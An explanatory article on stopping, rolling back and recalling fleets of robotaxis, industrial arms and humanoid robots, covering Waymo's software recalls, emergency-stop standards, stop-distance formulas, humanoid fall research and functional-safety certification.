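# Halting, rolling back and recalling fleets of robots and autonomous vehicles

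## What it takes to halt or reverse a fleet of machines

Robots and driverless vehicles of the same make usually run the same software. If that software has a fault, every unit has it, and someone must decide whether to stop the machines, limit what they do, restore an earlier version of the software or repair them all. A *fleet* is all the machines in service that share a design or software, whether one operator owns them or thousands of customers do. Most of what the public knows about stopping and repairing fleets comes from robotaxis, the driverless cars that carry paying passengers, because their makers must report safety defects to the US government and many people see when a car stalls in a city street. Factory arms, household robots, walking robots and drones raise the same problem, but the engineering is different and often the law is too.

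### One fault, many copies

Mechanical parts wear out at different times in different machines. Brake pads wear faster under some drivers and on some hills, so their failures are spread over months or years, and the early ones give warning of the rest. A software fault, by contrast, is present in every copy from installation and appears when a machine meets the circumstances that trigger it. If those circumstances are rare, the fault appears in isolated cars. If they affect the whole fleet at once, as a power cut or a lost data connection can, hundreds of machines may fail within minutes. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when one cause disables several supposedly independent machines, or several supposedly independent safety channels inside one machine.

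Two collisions in Phoenix show the mechanism on a small scale. On 11 December 2023, a car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, struck a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle, across a turn lane and a traffic lane. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) explained that the software had mispredicted where the pickup would go because the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed different ways. A second human driver might have repeated the first one's mistake, but the second Waymo car was very likely to do so because it was running the same code on much the same scene.

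Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in spring 2026 because they might slow down for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road without stopping. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. The share is often far lower for a mechanical defect, since only some units contain the bad part.

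Shared software also makes repairs easier, because one correction works for every unit. The manufacturer can often send it as an over-the-air update, meaning new software delivered by radio or internet link, so the machines don't need to visit a workshop. A faulty update can spread through the fleet just as easily.

The number of machines that a single fault can reach is growing fast. Waymo had confirmed only that it passed 2,000 vehicles in September 2025 (The Next Web, *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road*, 2026). By late November 2026 the figure was 4,488, apparently the entire fleet, based on two new recalls (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). The company wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). The cars are concentrated in a few places, with more than 1,200 in San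 Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, according to a Bloomberg breakdown cited by Herger (*4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, 2026).

Other operators are smaller or less open about their size. The Chinese company Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September 2026 and aims for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its stock-exchange filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles at the end of July, though that total may include other types, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026). Baidu's Apollo Go had reached 30 cities by October, but Baidu did not disclose its fleet size even for Shenzhen, where it advertised rapid growth, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026). Tesla had 1,507 driverless vehicles registered in Texas in mid-November, compared with Waymo's 1,321. A registered car is not necessarily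 carrying passengers yet, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026).

### Four kinds of action

The smallest action is to stop one machine so that it reaches a *safe state*, a condition in which the risk is acceptably low and which the machine can hold until someone intervenes. A person may trigger the stop with a button, a sensor may trigger it when somebody walks into a guarded area, or the machine's own software may do so. In a driverless car, that software is part of the *automated driving system* (ADS), the hardware and software that together do all the driving within set conditions. Those conditions are the system's *operational design domain* (ODD), and they include the types of road, the weather and the speeds it was designed for. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) defines an ADS in much the same way in its draft rules.

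A 2024 California law requires companies to give a remote human operator the ability to immobilize a vehicle, according to the California State Assembly briefing *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). That power is separate from *remote assistance*, in which staff advise a driverless vehicle, for example by confirming that a lane is closed, without steering or braking it.

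Confining or halting many machines requires a decision about a whole group, most of whose members are working normally at the time. The mildest measure is to shrink the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the machines are allowed to operate. After the flood incident, Waymo left its cars in service but used weather-related controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. The cars still had the defect but were much less likely to encounter floodwater. Stronger measures cut off network access, disable functions or take every unit out of service. Confining suspect machines in these ways is called *quarantine*.

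A *rollback* replaces a machine's current software with an earlier version. The earlier version already exists and has a record in service, so nobody has to understand the fault before acting. But a rollback only helps if the fault is newer than the version being restored. It probably would not have fixed the flood defect, because Waymo seems to have had no sound version to return to. Its report covers two generations of its driving system as they stood before 20 April 2026, with production dates that begin in March 2022.

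A *recall* is a formal campaign to repair, replace or withdraw products that have a safety defect or break a safety rule. A software recall need not bring vehicles to a dealership or take them out of service. On 12 January 2024, Waymo finished updating its fleet after the Phoenix collisions. It filed the recall in February and never interrupted its service. The recall halted no vehicles and added no repairs, but it created a public record and entitled the regulator to answers. For example, when Waymo filed the flood recall without a final remedy, NHTSA acknowledged it and required an amended report describing one.

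These actions can be combined in different ways. According to Rivers, Waymo had corrected the fault behind one of its two November 2026 recalls before filing it. For the other, the company had only put a restriction in place and was still working on the repair.

### Who owns the machines

How quickly these steps can be taken depends heavily on who owns the vehicles. Waymo does not sell its cars, the television station ABC15 noted in its coverage of the 2024 recall, so the company that writes the software also runs the depots and decides each morning which vehicles go out. Waymo applied the flood restrictions to all 3,791 vehicles on the day of the incident, and the federal report lists "No Owners" in its section on letters to owners.

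A manufacturer that has sold its machines has less control over them. It has to find the present owners, some of whom bought second-hand, and persuade them to act. A carmaker can send an over-the-air update, but the owner may have to accept it or bring the car within range of a network. A factory manager decides when a production line can stop, and may have had a robot fitted with tools and guards that its maker never saw. A household robot may be stored with its wireless link off and still have the old software when its owner next switches it on. For such fleets, the recall notice serves what Waymo described as its typical purpose, telling an owner about a required repair.

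The distinction is starting to become less clear even for robotaxis. 杨 (2026) reported in *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%* that Pony.ai's partners buy its vehicles and put them into service while Pony.ai collects a technology licence fee over each vehicle's life, and that Uber and others have committed to more than 4,000 vehicles on these terms. Because one company understands the software and another owns the cars, their contract has to settle which of them may ground the fleet. California's regulators have begun to allow for this arrangement. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV added the term "end user" for a person who owns or leases an autonomous vehicle and is not its manufacturer.

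Autonomous fleets differ from ordinary cars in timing, because the machines can fail together and a maker that owns them can restrict every one before it completes any recall paperwork. The Next Web concluded from the flood recall that these fleets "fail differently", at a scale that existing recall frameworks were not built for. They do fail differently, but the claim about scale is doubtful if it refers to numbers, because recalls of ordinary cars have run into the millions.

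### The usual order of events

Responses to a fleet fault usually follow the same steps: detect, contain, diagnose, fix, verify, and return to service. The steps overlap, and containment normally has to start before anyone knows the cause.

The machine itself may be the first to detect a problem. The unoccupied Waymo car in the flood incident registered potentially impassable water but wrongly drove on at reduced speed. Often the operator, a police officer or a passer-by notices first. Regulators have been poorly placed to detect problems. According to the California State Assembly briefing, the California DMV learned of cars stranded in traffic only through social media and the news, until rules of April 2026 required companies to report each case, including whether several of their vehicles were stuck at the same time. A United Nations regulation adopted in June 2026 also requires manufacturers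 to monitor their driving systems in service and report on them, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Whoever can act soonest, usually the operator, has to contain the problem. Waymo restricted its cars on 20 April, the day of the flood incident, and its safety board decided on a recall four days later. Regulators can also impose limits, and California's can now order a company to run fewer vehicles, narrow their operational design domain (the conditions they are designed to drive in), shorten their operating hours or put a human back on board.

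The manufacturer has to diagnose and repair the fault, since nobody else has the code. The time this takes varies considerably. Waymo began installing corrected software nine days after the Phoenix collisions and reached the last car 23 days later. It had no final remedy for flooded roads when it submitted its report on 6 May, sixteen days after the incident.

Verification is the easiest step to skip, because the job looks finished once an update is installed. In December 2025 Waymo recalled software that let its cars set off again while a school bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The company stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that all the affected vehicles already had the corrected version. Eleven months later NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction had worked. Most of the reported incidents dated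 from after 17 November 2025, when by Waymo's account the new software was on every car, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its...* Opening an inquiry does not establish that the correction failed. The number of incidents alone cannot show that it did nothing either, because the fleet was growing and more people may have been watching for the behaviour. But Waymo's own tests had evidently not settled whether the correction worked.

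Whoever imposed a restriction normally decides when to lift it. An operator lifts its own limits when it trusts the repair. In California, a company under a state restriction submits data on how it has dealt with the deficiency and asks the DMV to lift the limit. A return to service can fail. Waymo resumed freeway trips in June 2026 after an update for construction zones, but had withdrawn from freeways again by November.

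### The risks of stopping

Much of this procedure relies on stopping machines because a stopped machine is often safer than a moving one. But stopping has its own risks, and the best way to stop depends on the machine and its surroundings. A car that halts in a live lane may be hit from behind or hold up an ambulance. California calls the worst case an *immobilization*, in which a driverless vehicle stops in an active traffic lane and cannot go on until a human drives or retrieves it. San Francisco's transport authority complained in January 2023 of unplanned stops that lasted from minutes to hours. The risks are greater with larger fleets. More than 100 Apollo Go cars froze in traffic in Wuhan in spring 2026, and Waymo cars stood in San Francisco's streets during a power cut the previous December.

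Two Californian crashes recounted in the California State Assembly briefing show how a protective reaction can do harm. In October 2021, a diagnostic function in a Pony.ai test car misread a trivial rounding discrepancy as an error in the car's position. The driving system shut down, leaving the moving car without a driver, and within two and a half seconds the car had hit a street sign. Two years later, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. It should have stayed where it was, although staying put would be the worst response on a railway crossing.

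Braking also carries risk. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes that companies reported to the California DMV from 2018 to 2022. Needless braking may not have caused them, since drivers also rear-end human-driven cars. NHTSA investigated Cruise for inappropriate hard braking and closed the case in August 2024 after a software recall.

Other machines can also cause harm when they stop. An industrial arm that loses power may drop its load or stay clamped against the person the stop was meant to protect. A two-legged robot falls over if its motors shut off, and a drone falls on whatever is below if its rotors stop. A robot vacuum cleaner, by contrast, can nearly always stop safely where it is.

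## How a robot is brought to a safe stop

A factory arm bolted to the floor is the simplest robot to stop, and engineers developed the standard stopping methods for machines like it. Those methods assume that a machine without power is harmless. Most of the parts in a stop circuit make sure the power goes off even if one of them has failed.

### From the button to the brake

In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens divide the path of a stop signal into detection, evaluation and reaction. Their example of a complete chain is the company's reference circuit for a factory emergency stop.

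A red button or a sensor, such as a light curtain (a row of light beams across an opening), triggers the stop. Pressing the button mechanically forces apart two separate pairs of contacts. Current must flow through both pairs for the machine to run, so a cut cable also stops it.

Each pair of contacts feeds its own channel on a safety controller, an industrial computer that constantly checks itself for faults. The controller compares the two channels. If both have opened, someone has pressed the button. If only one has, a wire or contact has probably failed, but the controller still stops the machine and blocks a restart until someone finds the fault.

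The reaction is the part that removes power from the motors. The Siemens circuit has two heavy electrical switches called contactors. Either one can cut the power on its own, and the controller monitors both in case one sticks. Many newer robots don't use contactors for this. Instead, the electronics that feed each motor, called drives, block the signals to their own power transistors so that the motor can't produce torque.

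A robot arm without motor torque would sag under its own weight, so its joints have brakes. Springs press these brakes shut, and an electromagnet holds them open while the power is on. When the power fails, the brakes close without a command, a battery or a working computer.

Two channels protect against a single broken part but give much less protection against a common-cause failure, such as water in the cabinet or the same programming error in both channels.

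### Stop categories and drive functions

A machine can lose power at once or slow down first. IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The Danish motor manufacturer JVL quotes them in a drive manual, using the European edition, EN 60204-1. Modern drives carry out these stops with built-in functions defined in another standard, IEC 61800-5-2.

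| Stop category | What happens | Drive function | Suitable for an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off immediately | Safe torque off (STO) | Yes |
| 1 | The motors slow the machine under control, then lose power | Safe stop 1 (SS1) | Yes |
| 2 | The motors slow the machine under control and keep their power | Safe stop 2 (SS2) | No |

SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* match safe torque off with category 0 and the time-controlled form of safe stop 1 with category 1. *Stop Category*, an online glossary entry by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, rules out category 2 for emergencies. Category 2 leaves the motor powered, so it could move again if something else went wrong.

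A category 0 stop relies on the fewest parts, but the machine coasts until friction and its brakes stop it. A heavy arm at full speed can travel some distance and leave its programmed path. A category 1 stop can be shorter and keep to the path because the motors do the braking, but the drive must keep working a moment longer. The time-controlled version limits this dependence on the drive by cutting the torque after a fixed delay, whether or not the arm has slowed down. For an emergency stop, the designer chooses between categories 0 and 1 after a risk assessment.

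Under safe stop 2, the drive keeps the motor at a standstill and monitors its position. If the shaft moves beyond a set tolerance, the drive cuts the torque. Safe stop 2 suits short pauses, such as when a worker loads a part, because the robot can resume work without starting up again.

*Safely limited speed* lets the machine keep moving. The drive monitors the motor's speed and triggers a stop if it exceeds a set limit. Technicians rely on such a limit, commonly 250 mm/s, when they stand inside the guarded area to teach an arm its positions.

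### Emergency stops and protective stops

A person triggers an *emergency stop* by hand to avert or reduce a danger. A safety device triggers a *protective stop* automatically, for example when someone walks through a light curtain. Both can use the same controller and contactors. The protective stop is normally a *safety function*, meaning a function whose failure would immediately raise the risk. Designers treat the emergency stop as a supplement because it works only if somebody notices the danger, is close enough to a button and presses it in time.

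An emergency stop overrides every other function of the machine in every operating mode. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets out its design principles in ISO 13850. According to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the 2006 edition, the stop must stay in force until someone resets it by hand where it was triggered. The reset may permit a restart but must not cause one. The current edition, from 2015, keeps these rules.

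This matters when two people are working on the same machine. One presses the stop button and climbs into the cell to free a jammed part. The other walks past, sees the button pressed in and twists it back out. If that restarted the arm, it would resume its program with a person inside. A separate start command gives the second worker a reason to look into the cell first.

A report on machinery requirements from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the same rule. It also requires that stopping a machine stop connected equipment upstream and downstream if leaving that equipment running could be dangerous. For instance, if a robot at the end of a conveyor stops but the conveyor keeps running, heavy parts may pile up behind the robot.

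Protective stops can have looser restart rules. Some robots that share a workspace with a person resume by themselves when the person leaves, which is acceptable only if nobody can remain in the danger area undetected. In the cell that Ding and colleagues built, a worker has to acknowledge every stop on a control panel, even when the light curtain triggered it.

### How far away a person must be

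A light curtain protects people only if the machine has stopped before they reach it, so its position depends on how long the stop takes. ISO (2024) revised the calculation in the third edition of ISO 13855, published that November. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the new formula:

S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z

S is the smallest distance allowed between the safeguard and the danger, in millimetres. K is the speed at which a person or body part approaches. T is the time from when the person breaks the beam until the dangerous movement ends, including the delays in the sensor, controller and drive as well as the braking. D<sub>DS</sub> allows for how far someone can reach past the safeguard before it reacts. According to the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation, it covers reaching over, through and under the protective field, and was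 called C in the previous edition. Z is an added distance for other factors in the particular application.

Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm at 1,600 mm/s and the total stopping time is 0.5 seconds. The person covers 1,600 × 0.5 = 800 mm before the arm stops, so the light curtain must stand at least 800 mm from the danger, before any allowance for reach. If a hand could get 130 mm through the beams before the curtain reacted, the distance would rise to 930 mm, plus any supplement.

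The standard also uses 2,000 mm/s for the faster movement of hands and arms, and at that speed the same stop requires 1,000 mm. The distance S may never be less than 100 mm, however quickly the machine stops, according to Drives and Controls' *Safety standard EN ISO 13855*. A longer stopping time takes up more floor space, because at walking speed each additional tenth of a second moves the curtain another 160 mm away.

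The older calculation suited machines that stay in one place. BSI's *BS EN ISO 13855:2024* (2024), the British edition, lists a new method for mobile machines that people may approach from any direction. For these machines, the distance must also allow for the machine's own travel. A robot moving towards someone at 1,000 mm/s that brakes evenly to a stop in half a second covers another 250 mm, which raises the 800 mm in the example to 1,050 mm.

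### Arms that hold loads or people

For an arm, the safe state is usually a held position with the brakes on. Once the brakes have closed, staying in that state takes no power or computing, provided the gripper also keeps its hold on the load. A spring-closed gripper holds its load without power. A vacuum gripper loses suction when its pump stops, unless a reservoir and valve maintain the vacuum long enough for someone to lower or support the load.

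Freezing in place can still be wrong for the task. An arm holding a part inside a hot press may need to withdraw before it stops. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that automation teams should define approved exit states, so that a robot responds correctly when it loses its authorization to work. These exit states matter for a fleet because one halt order will reach arms in the middle of many different tasks.

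The brake becomes a hazard if the arm has pinned somebody. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a collision as usually having a brief impact followed by sustained contact. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work near people, limits force and pressure for each region of the body. A brake that closes during sustained contact can keep the arm pressed against the person. The safe state is then a released arm, and rescuers need a way to free the joints without turning the motors back on. They also have to support a heavy arm, since it may drop when the brake opens.

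ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, deals with both problems. Its 2011 edition already required robot axes to be movable without drive power in an emergency, and required a protective stop separate from the emergency stop. The current edition of Part 1, published in February 2025 (ISO, 2025), covers safe design, risk reduction and the information a manufacturer must supply. It treats the robot as an incomplete machine because the arm has no tool, task or surroundings until someone installs it. Part 2 covers installation.

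The 2025 revision states more explicitly how reliable a robot's safety functions must be and adds security requirements where an intrusion could affect safety. Together with ISO/TS 15066, the standard describes several ways for people and robots to work close together. The robot can stand still while a person is in its space, be guided by hand, slow down as someone approaches, or limit its force so that contact causes no injury. Part 1 does not apply where the public has access, so it does not cover household robots.

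### Surgical robots and drones

A surgical robot's instruments enter the patient through small incisions, and one may be gripping tissue or a blood vessel when the system stops. Pulling that instrument out automatically could tear whatever it holds, so the first safe state is to hold still. Staff then open the jaws, withdraw the instruments while watching them, and continue the operation by other means if necessary.

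Brakes can hold a surgical robot's arms still without power. Backup power keeps the camera image available while staff retract the instruments, and a mechanical release lets them open the instruments' jaws if the motors have failed. Holding the arms still is only a temporary solution, because the patient may urgently need the operation finished. A separate standard, IEC 80601-2-77, covers robotic surgical equipment.

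A multirotor drone cannot hold its position in the air without power. If its motors stop 100 m above the ground, it hits the ground in about 4.5 seconds at about 44 m/s, ignoring air resistance. Its safe state is on the ground, away from people, with the rotors stopped. Descending from 100 m at 3 m/s takes 33 seconds, and during that time the drone needs battery charge, working motors, a flight computer, and sensors for its orientation and height.

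Returning to the launch point is more demanding because the drone must also track its position, avoid obstacles and have enough charge. If satellite positioning has failed, landing immediately may be safer than returning, although the drone could be over water or a road. A parachute reduces the dependence on the motors but not the uncertainty about where the drone will land. Cutting the rotors in flight is a last resort, for when a collision would do more harm than the fall.

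### Robots that have to balance

A two-legged robot stays upright only because its computer keeps adjusting its joints. The standards assume a machine becomes safe when it loses power, but a walking robot falls over, a problem Ding and colleagues call the "fail-passive gap". The robot's safe state is a balanced stand, a sit or a kneel. To reach any of these, it needs battery power, working joint motors, a sense of its own orientation and a functioning balance program.

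Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes the third generation of Digit, the company's humanoid for warehouses and factories, which at first had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new risk because Digit fell if communication with the controller failed.

Agility later added an onboard safety controller and a category 1 stop to Digit. In this type of stop, the actuators stay powered until the robot can stop without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. The Robot Report's *Agility Robotics shows off latest advances for Digit humanoid* (2025) reports that Agility demonstrated these features publicly in March 2025. Agility still kept the robots behind physical barriers because the changes did not make it safe to stand next to one.

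The Siemens group tested how much of a conventional stop chain would work with a humanoid. They put a Unitree G1, a small Chinese robot, in a partly enclosed cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres, where it carried one-inch cubes between two points on a conveyor. A light curtain guarded the open side. When someone broke the beams or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent the robot a wireless command to halt and stay balanced. If valid safety messages stopped arriving, a timer made the robot stand still.

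Established methods could assess everything up to the moment the command left the controller, but not the robot's response, because the computer that received the command and balanced the robot was not safety-rated. The group therefore did not claim a certified stop for the complete system. Identifying this gap is more useful than a general warning that humanoids are hard to certify, but the group did not close it.

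The balanced stand also fits the stop categories badly. A robot that stays standing keeps drawing power, which resembles category 2, but an emergency stop is not allowed to be category 2. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their stop to category 1, but they leave the classification open because it depends on whether and when the robot cuts its power. A robot that sat or knelt before cutting its power would fit category 1 better and have less far to fall.

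A stop can also come at a bad moment, such as mid-step with one foot in the air. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, studied which moments are survivable. Their fallback program brings the robot to a stable stand with both feet on the ground and its arms raised alongside its body. For a robot in state x, meaning its posture and movement at one instant, they define

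V(x) is the probability that the fallback reaches that stand within a time limit without the robot falling, having a forbidden collision or pushing a joint past its limit.

The robot counts as stoppable if V(x) is at least α, a threshold the designer chooses. With α at 0.99, for example, at least 99 of 100 stops from that state should succeed on average. Nobody can calculate V exactly for a machine with so many joints, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate it. They recorded states from a real robot, restarted a simulation from them, ran the fallback and noted whether it succeeded. Most states were easy to stop from and added little to the training, so later rounds concentrated on the states where the network's predictions were worst.

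The network then runs while the robot works and triggers the fallback if its estimate falls below α, before the robot reaches a state from which it can no longer stop. The worst error is to classify an unstoppable state as stoppable, and the targeted sampling produced fewer of these errors for the same amount of simulation. The monitor also ran on a real Unitree G1.

Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, point out that it gives a probability rather than a guarantee that a certifier could accept. It is also valid only for the fallback program, task and surroundings it was trained on. A software update that changed how the robots walked could make the estimates wrong across a whole fleet, so the manufacturer would have to recheck the monitor before releasing the update.

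Stopping time also affects how much space is needed around the robot. If a humanoid took two seconds to reach a stable stand, a person approaching at 1.6 metres per second would cover 3.2 metres in that time, more than the length of the Siemens cell.

### Digit 5 and the fall experiments

Agility says its newest model, Digit 5, can work without barriers. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the robot, unveiled in September 2026, detects people with its sensors and responds by avoiding them, stopping or sitting down. A promotional video shows it dropping to its knees when someone comes round a corner. Agility's chief technology officer said the response depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects.

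Agility's robots had logged more than 65,000 hours of operation, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). But earlier models had to work behind barriers, so those hours are weak evidence of how Digit 5 will behave among people. Agility also aims only for what it calls "cooperative safety", in which robots and people share a space at a safe distance. Working together on the same object, which the industry calls collaborative safety, is a harder problem.

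Some humanoids will fall whatever their stop function does, and several groups have studied how to reduce the damage. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compared ways for a Unitree G1 to fall. Switching the joint torque to zero, as a category 0 stop does, produced the highest accelerations and joint forces, with several impact peaks above 400 newtons. This result favours keeping the motors on during a fall. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a learned controller that accounts for how fragile each part of the robot is, which earlier methods typically neglected. A robot can control its fall in these ways only if its power and computer still work after the fault.

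Padding can reduce the impact when a robot falls. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) reports physical tests with a humanoid called PM01 that slipped, tripped over obstacles or lost power. Protective pads reduced the median impact pressure by 42.1%, from 19.5 to 11.3 megapascals, and the padded robot survived more than thirty consecutive falls without visible damage. These experiments measured how well a robot survives its own fall, and a robot that comes through undamaged could still badly injure a person underneath it.

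### The standard for balancing robots

No published ISO standard yet covers these machines. BSI, the British standards body, explained in the proposal for a new one that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of robots that move around, that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing machines, and that the one for service robots excludes industrial settings. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will apply to industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These robots may have two legs, four legs or wheels.

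The text was a working draft in June 2025. By June 2026, according to ISO, it was a committee draft that national standards bodies were reviewing. It still had to pass a wider vote before publication. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a project begun in March 2026 to adopt it as a European standard. A second part will cover installing such robots in a workplace. The draft leaves out drones, surgical robots and anything outside an industrial environment, so a humanoid in a home will need a different standard.

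### The lawsuit against Figure AI

While that standard is unfinished, manufacturers have more freedom to decide what an emergency stop on a humanoid should do, and a lawsuit alleges that one company abandoned work on an emergency stop button. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the Californian humanoid maker Figure AI, sued in federal court on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). The complaint says he tried to have the button added to protect employees near the robots, and that Figure cooperated at first but then more or less gave up, according to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*. He had also recommended keeping a certified emergency-stop system, according to *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a summary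 by the French law firm DDG.

Gruendel alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door. According to the complaint, a robot in impact tests produced more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that the claims were "falsehoods" it would discredit in court.

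If the refrigerator incident happened as Gruendel describes it, an emergency stop button would probably not have prevented it, because a punch lands before anyone can press a button. A button could have stopped the robot from striking again. Gruendel also asked Figure to move staff away from the robots, which would have protected the employee from the first blow.

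## How a stop function is certified and tested

A certificate for a stop function covers only that function of the robot. The designer has to define the function from end to end, for example by specifying that the arm's motors lose torque within 0.2 seconds when someone breaks the light curtain. The certificate sets an upper limit on how often the sensor, controller and switches involved may fail dangerously, meaning that the machine keeps running when it should stop. It does not cover whether the gripper keeps holding its load after the stop, or whether the arm was moving sensibly beforehand.

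A failure that stops the machine unnecessarily counts as safe, although it interrupts production. Engineers divide dangerous failures into those that the system's own diagnostics detect, so that it can stop the machine, and those that stay hidden. People discover a hidden failure, such as an unmonitored contactor that has welded shut, only when they test the stop or need it.

### The steps of ISO 13849-1

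Machine builders can use either ISO 13849-1 or IEC 62061 for this work. *Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, applies both standards to a circular saw whose blade must stop when the operator opens a door. A robot behind a gate poses the same problem.

The work begins with a risk assessment, in which the builder lists the ways the machine could hurt someone. The builder removes as many of these as possible by redesign, then adds guards and safety devices, and turns to warnings and training last because they are the least effective. ISO 13849-1 applies only where the chosen protection depends on a control system.

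For each such function, the builder sets a required performance level from a, the lowest, to e. The level depends on how bad the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. The saw could maim or kill, and its operator regularly opens the door to clear metal shavings, but the blade is easy to see and there is room to step back, so the required level is d. Without that room, it would be e. A standard for a particular type of machine may set the level instead, according to DGUV, the association of German accident insurers. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, for example, made level d the default for industrial robots.

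The standard allows five categories of architecture, which are unrelated to the stop categories for cutting motor power. Categories B and 1 have a single channel, and category 2 adds equipment that tests the channel at intervals. Categories 3 and 4 have two channels, so one fault cannot disable the stop, and a category 4 design must also tolerate an accumulation of faults. The Siemens emergency-stop circuit, with its paired contacts and contactors, has this two-channel form.

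The builder also needs failure data for each component. Switches and contactors wear with use, so their manufacturers quote a figure called B<sub>10D</sub>, the number of operations after which 10% of a sample have failed dangerously. The mean time to a dangerous failure is then

MTTF<sub>D</sub> = B<sub>10D</sub> / (0.1 × n)

where n is the number of operations a year. Lundteigen's contactor has a B<sub>10D</sub> of 2 million. If the operator opens the door once a day, the formula gives about 55,000 years. (No contactor lasts that long. The figure describes how rarely one fails during its useful life.) If the door opens every minute of a 16-hour day, the contactor's figure drops to 57 years, and the whole channel, including the door switch, comes to 52. The standard classes anything from 30 to 100 years as high.

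*Diagnostic coverage* is the share of dangerous failures that the system detects by itself. Lundteigen assumes 60% for the door switch and 75% for the contactor. The average, weighted by how often each part fails, is 73.6%. The course text calls this medium coverage and accepts a category 2 design. But by its own table, medium coverage starts at 90%, and a category 2 design with 73.6% reaches only level c, one level below what the saw needs. The builder would have to add a second channel or make the system detect more faults. Errors like this are a good reason to have someone else check the calculation.

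A second channel can fail from the same cause as the first, which is called a common-cause failure. IEC 62061 has a checklist that gives points for precautions, including 5 for routing each channel's cables separately, 10 for using sensors that work on different physical principles and 9 for immunity to electromagnetic interference. The total determines β, the share of failures that the calculation assumes will affect both channels at once. A design with 35 points or fewer gets a β of 10%, and one with more than 85 gets 1%.

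Finally, the builder calculates the level the design achieves, compares it with the required level and validates the design by analysis and testing. Builders can consult example circuits from IFA (2017), the German accident insurers' research institute, which cover every level from a to e down to the individual components but follow an earlier edition of the standard. According to iTeh Standards, a 2026 technical report, ISO/TR 13849-3, adds a more precise calculation using Markov models, which track a system as it moves between working and failed states.

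All these figures describe random hardware failures. Software does not wear out, so the standards govern how it is developed, through written requirements, modular design, testing and controlled changes. The failure rate on a certificate therefore does not include the chance of a programming error.

### Performance levels, SILs and ASILs

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, grades safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL), from 1 to 4. IEC 62061, its version for machinery, only goes up to SIL 3. Lundteigen's comparison matches these levels to the performance levels by their rate of dangerous failures per hour. The last column of the table applies the rates to a fleet of 10,000 robots that each run 5,000 hours a year, or 50 million hours in total.

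| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | SIL | Failures per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | 500 to 5,000 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 150 to 500 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 50 to 150 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 5 to 50 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 0.5 to 5 |

At 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the boundary between levels d and e, a robot running 5,000 hours a year would have one dangerous failure every 2,000 years on average. A fleet of 10,000 would have about five a year (10,000 × 5,000 × 10⁻⁷ = 5). Each failure would disable the stop on one robot. An injury could follow only if someone needed the stop before anyone found the fault. The failures would occur in different robots, about ten weeks apart on average, so the manufacturer could handle them by sending out spare parts. But a software error in the stop function could disable it in all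 10,000 robots at once.

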